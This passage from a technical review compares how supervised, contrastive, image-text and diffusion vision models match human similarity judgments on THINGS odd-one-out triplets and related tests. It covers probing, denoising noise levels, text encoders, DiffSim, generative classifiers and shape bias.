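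CLIP's low zero-shot score also seems less bad given which triplets it gets wrong. On triplets where VICE predicts that people nearly all agree, most ImageNet models choose wrongly 10% to 30% of the time. The CLIP models and ViT-G/14 make almost no errors there, even without a probe, so most of their errors must fall on triplets where people disagree.

To find out which concepts networks represent poorly, the team sorted triplets by the VICE dimension that best explained why people kept two objects together. They used only triplets that VICE predicts correctly, so a perfect score was possible. Networks represent food and animals well but do badly on sport and royalty, especially if they learned only from ImageNet. A crown and a throne do not look alike, and neither do a ball and a helmet, so a network probably needs to learn how people use such things or talk about them. This would fit the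 large advantage that image-text models and ViT-G/14 have on these two dimensions after probing.

However, no kind of training is best on every concept. Without a probe, image-text models are among the worst on vehicles, and the best ImageNet model beats ViT-G/14 on tools, technology, paper and liquids. In general, the dimensions that matter most to human choices are the easiest to recover with a linear fit.

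### Which properties the networks rely on

A network can pick the same odd one out as a person for a different reason. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, the researchers computed which image VGG-16, a supervised ImageNet network, would pick as the odd one out in each of 20 million triplets of THINGS photographs. They ran VICE on these choices and on 4.7 million human answers, which gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

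Raters judged whether each dimension was mainly visual, such as "round" or "green", or mainly semantic, such as "food-related", without knowing its source. Semantic dimensions dominated in people. The network had a much larger share of visual and mixed dimensions, as did four other networks, including CLIP, though CLIP's visual bias was smaller. Learning from captions, as CLIP does, seems to reduce the bias without removing it.

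The similarity tables for VGG-16 and people correlated moderately, at 0.55. The best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but even the dimensions in these pairs could represent different things. One network dimension seemed to represent animals, yet some animals scored very low on it, while cages and mesh scored high. A probe can reweight such a dimension but cannot easily remove its response to cages unless another part of the representation separates cages from animals.

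The researchers also removed one dimension at a time and recorded how the predicted choices changed. People's choices depended mostly on semantic dimensions, while the network's depended mostly on visual and mixed ones, even in many cases where the choices agreed. An odd-one-out score therefore tends to overstate how similarly people and the network organize concepts.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 162 networks in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They reduced each network's similarities over 22,248 THINGS photographs to 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other networks. People shown each dimension's highest-scoring images could find no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions and in 4% of the most shared ones, which mostly reflected kinds of object. Networks with more shared dimensions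 predicted human odd-one-out choices better (r = 0.76). Within a network, the more shared half of the dimensions predicted 42% of choices and the other half 37%.

The less shared dimensions contributed as much to a network's own distances as the shared ones did. This may partly explain why probing helps so much.

One comparison in this study is indirectly relevant to generative training. It used 25 networks from the Taskonomy project, which share an architecture and a set of images but each learned a different task. The network that learned to classify objects had the most widely shared dimensions, and the one that learned to remove noise had the least. This is only mildly discouraging for denoising, because the measure is agreement with other networks, most of which learned to recognise things, and because a diffusion model also trains at high noise levels, where content matters more.

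### Projection heads and objects that occur together

Self-supervised networks usually have a backbone, which turns the image into a representation, and a projection head, a small network that transforms the representation further before the loss compares the two views. Researchers normally discard the head after training, and Muttenthaler and colleagues took their self-supervised models' representations from the layer just before it.

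This may have lowered those models' scores. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Aubret, Triesch and Teulière, 2026) points out that two crops of one photograph can show different things, such as the food on a table and a fork beside it, and estimates that this happens in about 15% of ImageNet pairs. The loss then pulls the representations of "food" and "fork" together, so the network could learn which objects occur together without being explicitly trained to.

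To test this, they cut objects out of their backgrounds, so that no image contained any context, and compared each layer's similarities with counts of how often the objects share a scene in three large photograph collections. In most cases, some layer of the projection head matched the counts better than the backbone did. They then compared the same layers with the THINGS judgments, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that tends to give lower values than Spearman's. For each of five networks, the best head layer beat the backbone:

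| Network | Backbone | Best head layer |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3, ResNet-50 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 0.183 | 0.227 |
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 0.177 | 0.235 |
| MoCo-v3, ViT-B | 0.181 | 0.229 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 0.305 | 0.311 |

The comparison gives the head an advantage because it uses the best of several head layers but only one backbone layer. DINO's gain is tiny, and some head layers do much worse than the backbone. The choice of network matters more here than the choice of layer.

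The proposed explanation has better support. How often two objects occur together correlates with how similar people find them (tau 0.266, Spearman 0.374). Across 101 layers from 26 networks, the layers that matched the co-occurrence counts better also matched human similarity judgments better, with correlations of 0.52, 0.47 and 0.39 depending on the photograph collection. Even the highest correlation leaves nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained, and layers of the same network are not independent cases. Aubret and colleagues controlled which images appeared in pairs and showed that co-occurrence can improve classification, but they did not run that test for human similarity.

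If co-occurrence is part of what makes a representation human-like, there is some reason to expect generative models to have human-like representations. A model of whole images has to capture which objects appear in the same scene, because co-occurrence is part of the distribution it learns.

### Newer networks and masked autoencoders

Masked autoencoders are generative models, and the evidence on them is poor so far. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) compared ten representations with two sets of human similarity judgments, one from THINGS and one for ImageNet photographs, using Spearman correlations over pairs of categories.

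| Representation | Training | THINGS | ImageNet judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | images and captions | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| CVCL | one child's head-camera recordings | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| DINOv2-base | self-supervised | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| ViT-B/16 | supervised | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Masked autoencoder | generative | 0.29 | 0.23 |
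| Raw pixels | none | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Untrained ResNet-50 | none | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The masked autoencoder scored lowest of the trained networks on both sets, and barely above raw pixels on the ImageNet judgments. On a third measure, how often people confuse ten categories with each other, it scored below even the untrained network (0.44 against 0.53), although that comparison uses only 45 category pairs.

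The masked autoencoder may have done worse because the networks received enlarged thumbnails from the CIFAR collections, not the photographs that people had judged. The result may also depend on how one reads the network. In a word-learning test in the same study, one way of reading the masked autoencoder extended a new word to 22 of 48 unrelated images, while another extended it to none. Even so, the study shows little sign that learning to reconstruct images brings a network closer to human judgments.

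The ranking of the other networks varies much more between tasks, so a claim that one is more human-like than another needs to name the task. The supervised ViT-B/16 is far behind ResNet-50 on THINGS but slightly ahead on the ImageNet judgments. SigLIP beats DINOv2 on THINGS in Vera's comparison, but on the ImageNet triplets of *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, DINOv2 scored 53.6% with nothing fitted and SigLIP scored 47.1%.

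Some regularities hold across kinds of training. Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that as the psychological distance between two things grows, people's tendency to generalise from one to the other falls steeply at first and then levels off. Carstensen, Favila and Frankland, in *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard’s Universal Law of Generalization*, used distances from 24 networks in place of psychological distance and human similarity ratings in place of generalisation. A Gaussian curve, which levels off in this way, accounted for 85% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 68% for a straight line. The networks' distances also accounted for about 87% of the variation in distances derived from the ratings, compared with 8% for raw pixels.

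These percentages describe averages over groups of image pairs, which removes much of the scatter, so they are less informative about any single pair. The networks also consistently underestimated how similar people find very similar things, such as two photographs of giraffes. Supervised, self-supervised and image-text models all followed the law, so it does not help to choose between training objectives.

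### Asking vision-language models directly

Researchers can prompt vision-language models, which take images and text as input, for similarity judgments directly. The models answer by generating text, not images, so their success is not evidence about the effects of training on image generation.

In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had several vision-language models rate the similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photographs from 1 to 9. They built an eight-dimensional map from each model's ratings, rotated and stretched it to fit a human map, and correlated the two maps dimension by dimension. The average correlation was 0.76 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.75 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 0.65 for distances from a CLIP-type network and 0.54 for a supervised ResNet-50. The biggest difference was on the red-green dimension,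 where Qwen's correlation was 0.75 and those of the CLIP-type network and the ResNet-50 were close to zero.

They then used each map to predict how people had sorted rocks into ten geological categories. With a simple model of categorisation, the GPT-4o map accounted for 89.5% of the variation in people's answers and the map built from human ratings for 83.5%. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, which made the human map noisy, so its lower score doesn't show that GPT-4o captures human similarity better than people's own ratings do. When the researchers added five more rated properties and let the dimensions differ in weight, the gap shrank, with scores of 92.8% and 92.1%.

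The vision-language models also had an easier task than the networks they beat. They could compare both pictures directly, whereas a zero-shot score uses representations that the network computed separately for each picture. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) reports a score of 62.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a different set of triplets, but that model also received all the images together. Such scores measure a system's answers, which may draw on text in its training data about what people find similar, and its concept geometry could still be quite different.

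### What ready-made networks can show about objectives

A survey can refute general claims with a few counterexamples. AlexNet shows that a less accurate classifier can match human judgments better than a more accurate one, and SimCLR shows that a network can get 40% of the way from chance to the ceiling without category labels. It is much harder to attribute a difference to the training objective, because pretrained networks also differ in training time, image augmentation and many other details.

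Differences in training recipe could explain some or all of the advantage that Muttenthaler and colleagues found for contrastive models. They tested two ResNet-152s from different sources that had learned the same ImageNet categories with the same type of loss. After probing, one scored 50.7% and the other 56.0%. That gap is nearly as large as the one between SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which is supposed to show the benefit of contrastive training. The weights for SimCLR and MoCo-v2 came from one software library, while those for Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg came from their own developers, so their recipes may have differed too. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and offer their smaller matched groups as a partial remedy.

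The finding that architecture hardly matters is also limited, because the sixteen matched architectures were all convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The supervised vision transformers that learned from the standard ImageNet categories scored between about 37% and 42%, roughly ten points lower, but most of them also used a different loss, so the survey cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of the loss. Mahner and colleagues found no significant effect of architecture on how widely networks share their dimensions. But *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, which tested over 200 networks on three tasks of matching pictures to a sample, reports that both architecture and scale affect the match with people. The tasks differ enough that both results could be right.

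Ready-made networks are also a biased sample. Mahner and colleagues point out that people build and publish networks for tasks they find useful, which could by itself make the networks resemble us and one another. Unusual objectives may be missing from the sample even if they work well. For example, in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), training on very coarse labels produced a closer match to THINGS judgments than any of the ready-made networks compared, including DINO and CLIP.

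The natural zero-shot baselines for diffusion models are a supervised ResNet-50, at about 51%, and SimCLR, at about 47%. If a diffusion model scores a few points above or below them, its training objective may not be the reason, since an adjustment as small as label smoothing can change a supervised network's score by about as much.

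## Diffusion models on the odd-one-out task

Linhardt and colleagues tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on THINGS, and all three scored below the average of the networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues had surveyed. There was reason to expect higher scores, because diffusion models had trained on far more images than ImageNet contains and had made mistakes similar to people's when used as classifiers.

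### From a photograph to an odd one out

Extracting a representation of an existing photograph from a diffusion model takes a few extra steps. First, Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses the photograph into a latent, a small grid of numbers. This reduces a 256 by 256 pixel photograph from nearly 200,000 numbers to about 4,000, arranged in a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each position.

Linhardt and colleagues then add noise to the latent. They give the noise level as a percentage of the steps between a clean image and pure noise, so a level of 30% doesn't mean the result is 30% noise.

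Next they run the denoiser once on the noisy latent, without generating a picture. The denoiser is a U-Net. Its down-sampling blocks shrink the grid in stages, a middle block (the bottleneck) processes the smallest version, and up-sampling blocks enlarge it again. Skip connections also pass each down-sampling block's output directly to the up-sampling block at the same scale. The researchers record the output of every block separately.

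Each recorded output is a grid with a long list of numbers at every position. Averaging these lists across positions gives a single list that represents the photograph. If one of the numbers responded to fur, its average would be high for any picture with a lot of fur, wherever the fur was. The researchers then score this representation the same way as any other network's, on the larger THINGS release.

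They do this for every block at many noise levels and report the best result, which slightly favours the diffusion models.

### The scores

The table shows each model's best score without text input. The last two columns show the score of the model's text encoder when given only the names of the three objects.

| Model | Best score from pictures | Rescaled | Score from names alone | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
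| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.31% | 0.35 | 44.30% | 0.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 43.29% | 0.29 | 48.47% | 0.45 |
| Stable Diffusion Turbo | 45.47% | 0.36 | 48.47% | 0.45 |

Diffusion models given only images score about a third of the way from chance to the noise ceiling. They fall between Barlow Twins (42.4%) and SimCLR (47.3%), both trained on ImageNet without labels, and well below a supervised ResNet-50 (51.0%). CLIP ViT-L/14 is only slightly higher than the diffusion models, at 46.7%.

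This is fairly strong evidence that learning to generate a huge variety of pictures is not enough to make a network's own distances human-like. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the denoising loss in particular, because the networks in this comparison also differ in data, architecture and use of text. Even among the three Stable Diffusion models, scores differ by about two points. Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion 2 distilled to need fewer generation steps, scores higher than 2.1.

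### Why a later block beats the bottleneck

The second up-sampling block gives the best score in all three models, although in version 1.5 the bottleneck scores almost as well. Earlier research on smaller diffusion models trained without text suggested that the bottleneck carried most of the meaning, with concepts corresponding to directions in its representation.

Linhardt and colleagues speculate that Stable Diffusion's training images are too varied for the bottleneck to represent concepts in such a simple way. Another possible explanation is that the U-Net's skip connections carry information around the bottleneck, so the bottleneck doesn't need to contain everything the network uses. By the second up-sampling block, the network has combined the bottleneck's output with information from the deeper down-sampling blocks. The last blocks then have to estimate the noise at every position,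 which takes fine detail. The paper leaves open how much the architecture itself matters.

Diffusion transformers, which replace the U-Net with a stack of similar layers, provide some support for the part about fine detail. In *Representation Alignment for Generation*, Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) studied SiT, a diffusion transformer trained to generate ImageNet pictures. When they fitted a linear classifier to each of its 28 layers, accuracy peaked at layer 20 and then fell quickly. They suggest that the later layers have to move away from meaning to produce fine detail. SiT has no bottleneck, so a peak somewhat past the middle is not unique to U-Nets.

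The bottleneck is still useful for steering what a model generates. In *Diffusion Mental Averages*, Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn start from 1,000 noise samples and a prompt such as "cat". At each early generation step, they adjust the samples to move their bottleneck representations towards the average. This produces one sharp picture of a typical cat. When a word covers several kinds of thing, as "crane" covers a bird and a machine, they sort the samples by kind using CLIP, which separates the kinds more clearly than diffusion representations do. So a layer can be good for controlling generation even when its distances are a poor guide to which things belong together.

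Linhardt and colleagues also checked whether different blocks represent different concepts. They used the representation at each block to predict each image's values on the VICE dimensions, which are interpretable properties fitted to human answers. The shallower blocks best predicted red, green and yellow, while the second up-sampling block best predicted most other dimensions. They found little sign that abstract concepts are represented deeper in the network than concrete ones.

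### What noise does to the score

The score hardly changes up to a noise level of about 30%, and then it falls. Most VICE dimensions remain about equally predictable up to 40%. From 80% on, the picture that the denoiser reconstructs in a single step is barely identifiable, so there is little left to compare. In the first down-sampling block, heavy noise can push the score below 33.3%, because several pairs of images end up with exactly the same similarity and the researchers count ties as wrong.

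Classification accuracy, by contrast, usually peaks at an intermediate noise level. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, explain the peak with a simplified model of images:

x₀ = Uₖa + δŨₖe

Here x₀ is an image of class k. The first term is the part of the image in directions specific to its class, with random amounts a. The second is detail unrelated to the class, such as the background, in other directions with random amounts e. The constant δ sets the strength of the detail. If the denoiser can identify the image's class, its best estimate of the clean image multiplies the class part by 1/(1 + σ²) and the detail by δ²/(δ² + σ²), where σ is the strength of the noise.

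Suppose δ is 0.2. At σ = 0.2, the denoiser keeps 96% of the class part and 50% of the detail. At σ = 1, it keeps 50% of the class part and 4% of the detail, so the class part stands out much more. But as the noise grows, the denoiser's estimate of the class also becomes less certain and mixes in directions that belong to other classes. The representation is best for classification at the noise level where this loss begins to outweigh the benefit of removing detail.

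Li, Zhang and colleagues found the same peak in real diffusion models on several image datasets. The peak faded when they trained a model on so few images that it began to memorise them, presumably because the model had not learned the general structure of the classes.

Stable Diffusion doesn't show much of a similar peak on THINGS, though we would expect one if unrelated detail were keeping its score low. A few VICE dimensions become slightly easier to predict with some noise. The lack of a fitted read-out can't explain the difference, because the pattern across noise levels stays the same after probing. Moderate noise may have little fine detail left to remove, since Stable Diffusion's autoencoder has already discarded much of it and averaging over positions probably removes more.

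### Naming the object in the prompt

Stable Diffusion normally receives a text prompt, so Linhardt and colleagues repeated the test with the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the object's name. With this prompt, the score barely depended on the noise level. In version 2.1, the bottleneck and neighbouring blocks scored higher at high noise with the prompt than at any noise level without it.

However, the prompt names the object in the picture. At the highest noise levels, almost nothing of the photograph is left, so the denoiser has to rely on the prompt. The score then depends mostly on how similarly the text encoder represents the three object names. In versions 2.1 and Turbo, the names alone score 48.47%, higher than any image representation obtained without text. A high score under heavy noise is therefore no evidence that learning to remove noise leads a model to organize concepts as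 humans do.

The result does not depend on having the object's exact name, since captions written by a separate captioning model worked about as well. In that case, though, the captioning model has already recognised the object.

### What a linear probe recovers

When the model is given no text, a linear probe raises the scores substantially. Linhardt and colleagues fitted a probe for each block, and the second up-sampling block still scored highest. After probing, Stable Diffusion 2.1 does slightly better than supervised and self-supervised networks that learned from much less data, but worse than contrastive image-text models. In the earlier survey, a probed ResNet-50 and SimCLR scored about 56%, and the image-text models scored about 60% or more. If the two studies' probes are comparable, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores between these two groups.

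This gap is a little surprising, since Stable Diffusion was also trained on an enormous number of captions. CLIP's image network receives only the image and has to produce a representation that matches the caption. Stable Diffusion's denoiser receives the caption as an input, so it doesn't have to infer as much of the caption's content from the image. This difference may be why captions seem to improve a diffusion model's representation of images less, though that explanation is speculative.

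The network may also contain the information in a form that a linear transformation can't extract. Linhardt and colleagues suggest trying more flexible transformations. These would probably raise the score, but would also make it harder to tell how much of the agreement came from the network and how much from the fitting.

### Do cosines and averaging hide the similarity?

Linhardt and colleagues tested several alternatives to averaging over positions, which discards where things are and so might explain the low zero-shot scores. On a million triplets, averaging did better than taking the maximum over positions and at least as well as keeping the whole grid. Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, helped slightly, but almost all of the gain came from first subtracting the average representation from every image.

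Keeping the whole grid isn't a very good alternative, though, because it compares the same position in both pictures. If a cat is on the left in one picture and on the right in the other, the cat is compared with background.

Song, Liu and Shou, in *DiffSim*, solve this problem with the network's own attention layers. In such a layer, each position in an image has a query, a key and a value, which are three lists of numbers. The layer compares the position's query with the keys of all positions and then averages the values, giving the best matches the most weight. DiffSim runs this once within image A and once with image B supplying the keys and values:

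score(A, B) = cos( attn(Q_A, K_A, V_A), attn(Q_A, K_B, V_B) )

The second term is a version of image A assembled from the matching parts of image B. The cosine is high if B contains things similar to those in A, wherever they appear in B. The method also computes the score with A and B swapped and adds the two scores.

The effect was large on NIGHTS, a collection of 20,019 triplets in which people chose which of two variations looks more like a reference image. Replacing plain cosines with DiffSim raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's agreement with people from 66.75% to 86.82%, where chance is 50%. The same change raised agreement only from 81.00% to 86.41% for DINOv2, a successor to DINO. Plain cosines can therefore underestimate a diffusion model's agreement with people by a lot, and by more than they do for some other networks.

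The gain on THINGS would probably be smaller, because averaging over positions already avoids the mismatched positions that apparently hurt DiffSim's plain cosines. Plain cosines may have other problems, however. *An analysis of representation similarities in latent diffusion models* reports anomalies with unusually large values in Stable Diffusion's representations, and a few of these could dominate an average.

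NIGHTS also tests a different kind of similarity. Its pictures are variations on one subject, so people mostly compare things like layout, pose and colour, and never have to decide whether a cat is more like a dog or a candelabra. It also makes sense to discount the score somewhat because Song and colleagues chose the best layer and noise level for each benchmark, and because Stable Diffusion 2.1, a close relative of the model they used, generated the NIGHTS pictures.

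DiffSim also favours appearance in other tests. Its clearest advantage was in recognising artistic style, where it scored 97.40% on a benchmark of 508 styles, against 87.20% for DINOv2. On Dreambench++, another benchmark based on human judgments, DINOv2 was slightly ahead (72.25% against 71.50%). Given a picture of cats, DiffSim sometimes retrieved pictures of dogs with similar backgrounds. Song and colleagues say cropping to the subject can help.

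SDXL, a larger model than Stable Diffusion 1.5, did worse on all seven benchmarks when Song and colleagues applied the same method to both. SDXL scored 78.05% on NIGHTS. They suggest that attention becomes more diffuse in larger models.

### Does detail outweigh kind?

The cats and dogs suggest that other properties may outweigh kind in a diffusion model's distances, but there is good evidence that the model's representations still contain information about kind. In *Revelio*, Kim (2025) broke representations from intermediate diffusion layers into sparse features, only a few of which are active for any one image, and found some that respond to particular dog breeds, such as the Samoyed. The large gain from probing also suggests that the information is present.

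Background and layout seem more likely than fine texture to outweigh an object's kind. Moderate noise removes texture but leaves most of the background and layout intact, and it has little effect on the score. The analysis by Li, Jia and colleagues separates the stable part of a representation from the rest. Cropping an image also changes the rest, so it can include properties at a much larger scale than texture.

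This explanation is incomplete, because Stable Diffusion still performed worse than the image-text models even with a probe that could reduce the influence of background. The network either lacks the remaining information or mixes it with other properties in a way that no linear transformation can undo.

### Does the text encoder supply the meaning?

Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) argue in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* that the meaning comes from the text encoder and that the diffusion process only turns it into a picture. They used ratings of 1,000 concrete nouns on 229 attributes. For example, people had rated from 1 to 5 how dangerous and how lightweight a bear is.

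The researchers used each noun as a one-word prompt for Stable Diffusion and generated 50 images from it. They recorded activations from the layers of CLIP's text encoder, and from the U-Net's bottleneck and output at each of the 50 denoising steps. Then they fitted linear models to predict the ratings from each representation and tested them on held-out nouns.

Predictions were most accurate from the final layer of the text encoder, less accurate from the bottleneck, and least accurate from the U-Net's output, where the error grew during the early steps and then levelled off. Still, 99.74% of the linear models fitted to the final output did significantly better than chance, so the output retains much of the meaning. Attributes unrelated to appearance, such as "do you love it?", were easier to predict on average than physical ones, such as whether a thing has corners. This is surprising for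 an image generator, though less so if the meaning comes from text.

Braunstein and colleagues also counted pairs of attributes that are unrelated in people's ratings but related in the linear models. These made up 3.7% of pairs in the text encoder, 10.1% in the bottleneck and 20.2% in the U-Net's output. The attributes seem to become harder to separate as the process moves from words to pixels.

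The experiment favors the text encoder, because the prompt is the only source of information about the noun and each run starts from different random noise. The U-Net could still make an attribute easier to read out linearly, but the results show that it generally doesn't. They don't show how much a denoiser learns from images, since the U-Net was never given a photograph of the object named in the prompt. As a next step, Braunstein and colleagues propose testing diffusion models that don't use language.

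The results on THINGS are more mixed. Names alone score about five points higher than pictures alone in version 2.1, but about one point lower in version 1.5. Pictures alone, with no prompt, also score well above chance, so the denoiser must get some human-like structure from the image itself. Captions may still have influenced that structure during training. The text encoder is a good explanation for the scores with prompts, but it can't fully explain the scores without them.

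### Why newer generators are harder to interpret

SiT learned from ImageNet images with category labels but no captions. Yu and colleagues measured how much it agrees with DINOv2 about which images are nearest neighbours. SiT agreed with DINOv2 more than a masked autoencoder did, but less than the contrastive network MoCo-v3 did. Its agreement rose slowly with model size and training time. This is weak evidence that diffusion models are more human-like than masked autoencoders and less so than contrastive models, because DINOv2 is a poor substitute for people. In Vera's comparison, DINOv2 matched THINGS judgments less well than a supervised ResNet-50 did.

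Yu and colleagues then used DINOv2 to train the generator. Their method, representation alignment (REPA), adds a second term to the loss:

L = L_denoising − λ · average over patches of sim(y, h)

Here y is DINOv2's representation of a patch of the clean image, h is the output of a small trainable network applied to the diffusion model's representation of the same patch in the noisy image, and λ sets how much the match counts. With REPA, SiT needed fewer than 400,000 training steps to match the image quality it otherwise reached after 7 million.

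REPA also makes the diffusion model's representation depend on the network it learns to match. A linear classifier on SiT's representation reached 57.3% accuracy on ImageNet when the target was a masked autoencoder, and 68.8% when it was the image-text model SigLIP, the highest-scoring target. If a generator trained this way did well on the odd-one-out task, its performance might come from the target network, and in SigLIP's case partly from the captions people wrote.

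It is unclear how much concept geometry REPA passes on. In *What Matters for Representation Alignment*, Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) compared 27 target networks. A target's ImageNet accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the generated images (absolute correlation 0.26). Its spatial structure, meaning how the similarity of two patches depends on the distance between them, correlated much more strongly (above 0.84). They therefore improved REPA by reducing the part of the target that all the patches of an image share. Averaging over positions preserves that shared part, so their version may pass on less of the information that the odd-one-out test uses.

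Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) go further in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*. They replace Stable Diffusion's autoencoder with a frozen network such as DINOv2 and train a decoder to turn its representations back into pictures. The diffusion model then learns to remove noise from DINOv2 representations. A linear classifier reaches about 8% accuracy on the latents of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, compared with 84.5% on those of DINOv2. The generator's input therefore contains DINOv2's concept geometry before the generator has learned anything. Zheng and colleagues recommend representation autoencoders as the new default for diffusion transformers.

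As of late 2026, there appear to be no published THINGS tests of diffusion transformers, with or without these methods, or of autoregressive image generators, which predict each piece of a picture from the earlier ones. The 162 networks that Mahner and colleagues compared include neither type. The direct evidence therefore comes from three related U-Nets trained with captions and released in 2022 and 2023. A useful next test would be to score SiT with and without REPA, alongside DINOv2. This would show how much of any human-like structure comes from learning to generate and how much comes from the DINOv2 features that REPA uses as a target.

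## Behavioural tests in which generative models looked more human

Stable Diffusion's odd-one-out scores come from distances inside the network. Other tests measure the whole model's behaviour, such as which label it gives a picture or how well it predicts a picture. Generative models have come closer to people than supervised and contrastive models on some of these tests, though a simple blur accounts for part of their success.

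### How a generator becomes a classifier

Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, use diffusion models to label photographs. If a photograph shows a cat and the possible labels are "cat", "dog" and "candelabra", they add noise to the photograph and run the denoiser once for each label, with prompts such as "a photo of a cat". They choose the label whose result is closest to the original, because the right prompt should help the model fill in what the noise has hidden.

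The justification is Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

where x is the image and y is a label. The denominator p(x) is the same for every label, and so is p(y) if all labels are equally likely beforehand. The most probable label is therefore the one that makes the image most probable. A supervised model estimates the left side directly, while a generative classifier works it out from p(x | y).

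A diffusion model can't compute p(x | y) exactly, but its denoising error provides a bound on the logarithm of it. Clark and Jaini use a weighted version of that error as a substitute and choose the label y that minimises

average over t and ε of w(t) · ‖x − x̂(xₜ, y, t)‖²

Here x̂ is the model's estimate of the clean image from the noisy image xₜ and the label, ε is the random noise, and t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The weight w(t) is exp(−7t), so an error at t = 0.5 counts about 3% as much as the same error at t = 0. This function was chosen because it resembled weights that had worked well on one dataset, so the result only approximates a likelihood.

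*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) describes essentially the same method and shows why every label should be tested with the same noise. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog, the error varied much more from one noise sample to another than the difference in error between the prompts "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" did. Reusing the noise reduced the computation Clark and Jaini needed for classification by a factor of about 100, and dropping unlikely labels early reduced it by another factor of eight to ten. Classification still took tens of runs per label on average, which is too slow for practical use.

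The method classifies reasonably well. On ImageNet, Clark and Jaini report 61.9% accuracy for Stable Diffusion and 62.7% for Imagen, a Google diffusion model that works directly on pixels. CLIP reached 75.1%, but only 63.4% when they first shrank its images to 64 × 64 pixels, the size that Imagen takes. Imagen generates a small picture and enlarges it with two further models, which classify poorly because the small picture already determines most of the result and the prompt has little effect.

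### Shape bias and error consistency

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used this method to compare Imagen and Stable Diffusion with people. They also tested Parti, an autoregressive model that predicts an image piece by piece and can compute p(x | y) exactly. The test has 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. Ninety people had sorted these images into 16 categories in 85,120 trials.

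One set combines the shape of one thing with the texture of another, for example a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People average 96%, and individuals range from 92% to 99%. All three generators fall within that range.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on all 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
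| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt per label | 80% | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per label | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large supervised model | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Shape bias excludes images for which the model named neither the shape nor the texture, so a model could score highly while recognising very little. When Clark and Jaini counted all the images, Imagen still named the shape correctly on 84.4% of them, compared with 72.5% for Stable Diffusion and 51.6% for CLIP.

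The gap in shape bias between CLIP and the generators depends on how many prompts CLIP gets per label. With one prompt per label, as each generator had, CLIP's shape bias is 80%, 12 to 19 points below the generators. With 80 prompts, it is 35 to 42 points below.

Error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced, measures whether two observers get the same images right and wrong:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

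where p_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share one would expect if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 70% of images. By chance, both would be right on 49% and both wrong on 9%, so p_exp is 0.58. If they actually match on 71% of images, κ is 0.13/0.42, or 0.31.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret κ between two equally accurate observers as the share of images on which one would copy the other's answer, while answering independently on the rest. They also warn that κ can't be high when the observers' accuracies differ a lot. In the extreme case, an observer who is always right has a κ of 0 with anyone who makes mistakes.

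Imagen's score of 0.31 was the highest any model had reached, though people agreed with each other considerably more than that. Stable Diffusion and Parti scored below CLIP with 80 prompts, so generative models as a group did not outperform it. When Klein and colleagues computed confidence intervals for this benchmark, the gap between people and models remained, but many of the differences between models were not statistically significant, so a lead of 0.03 is weak evidence about training objectives.

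Jaini and colleagues also found that the generators' errors on the shape-texture images clustered with people's, while the other networks' errors clustered with each other. They then gave diffusion models the ambiguous drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit, with a prompt for one of the two, and the models produced that animal in the position where people see it. They tried only four ambiguous images, so it's hard to say how general the effect is.

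### Is it generation or blur?

Jaini and colleagues suspected that noise caused much of the shape bias. Texture is mostly fine detail, and noise hides fine detail first. Across about 60 models, those that did better on blurred images also tended to have a stronger shape bias (r = 0.59).

They then trained a supervised ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with the kind of noise that diffusion models use. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they also added noise to the test images. This network cannot generate images, so noise can produce a large shape bias without a generative objective. With noise in the test images as well, the network's errors did not become more human. Error consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.18, and accuracy also fell.

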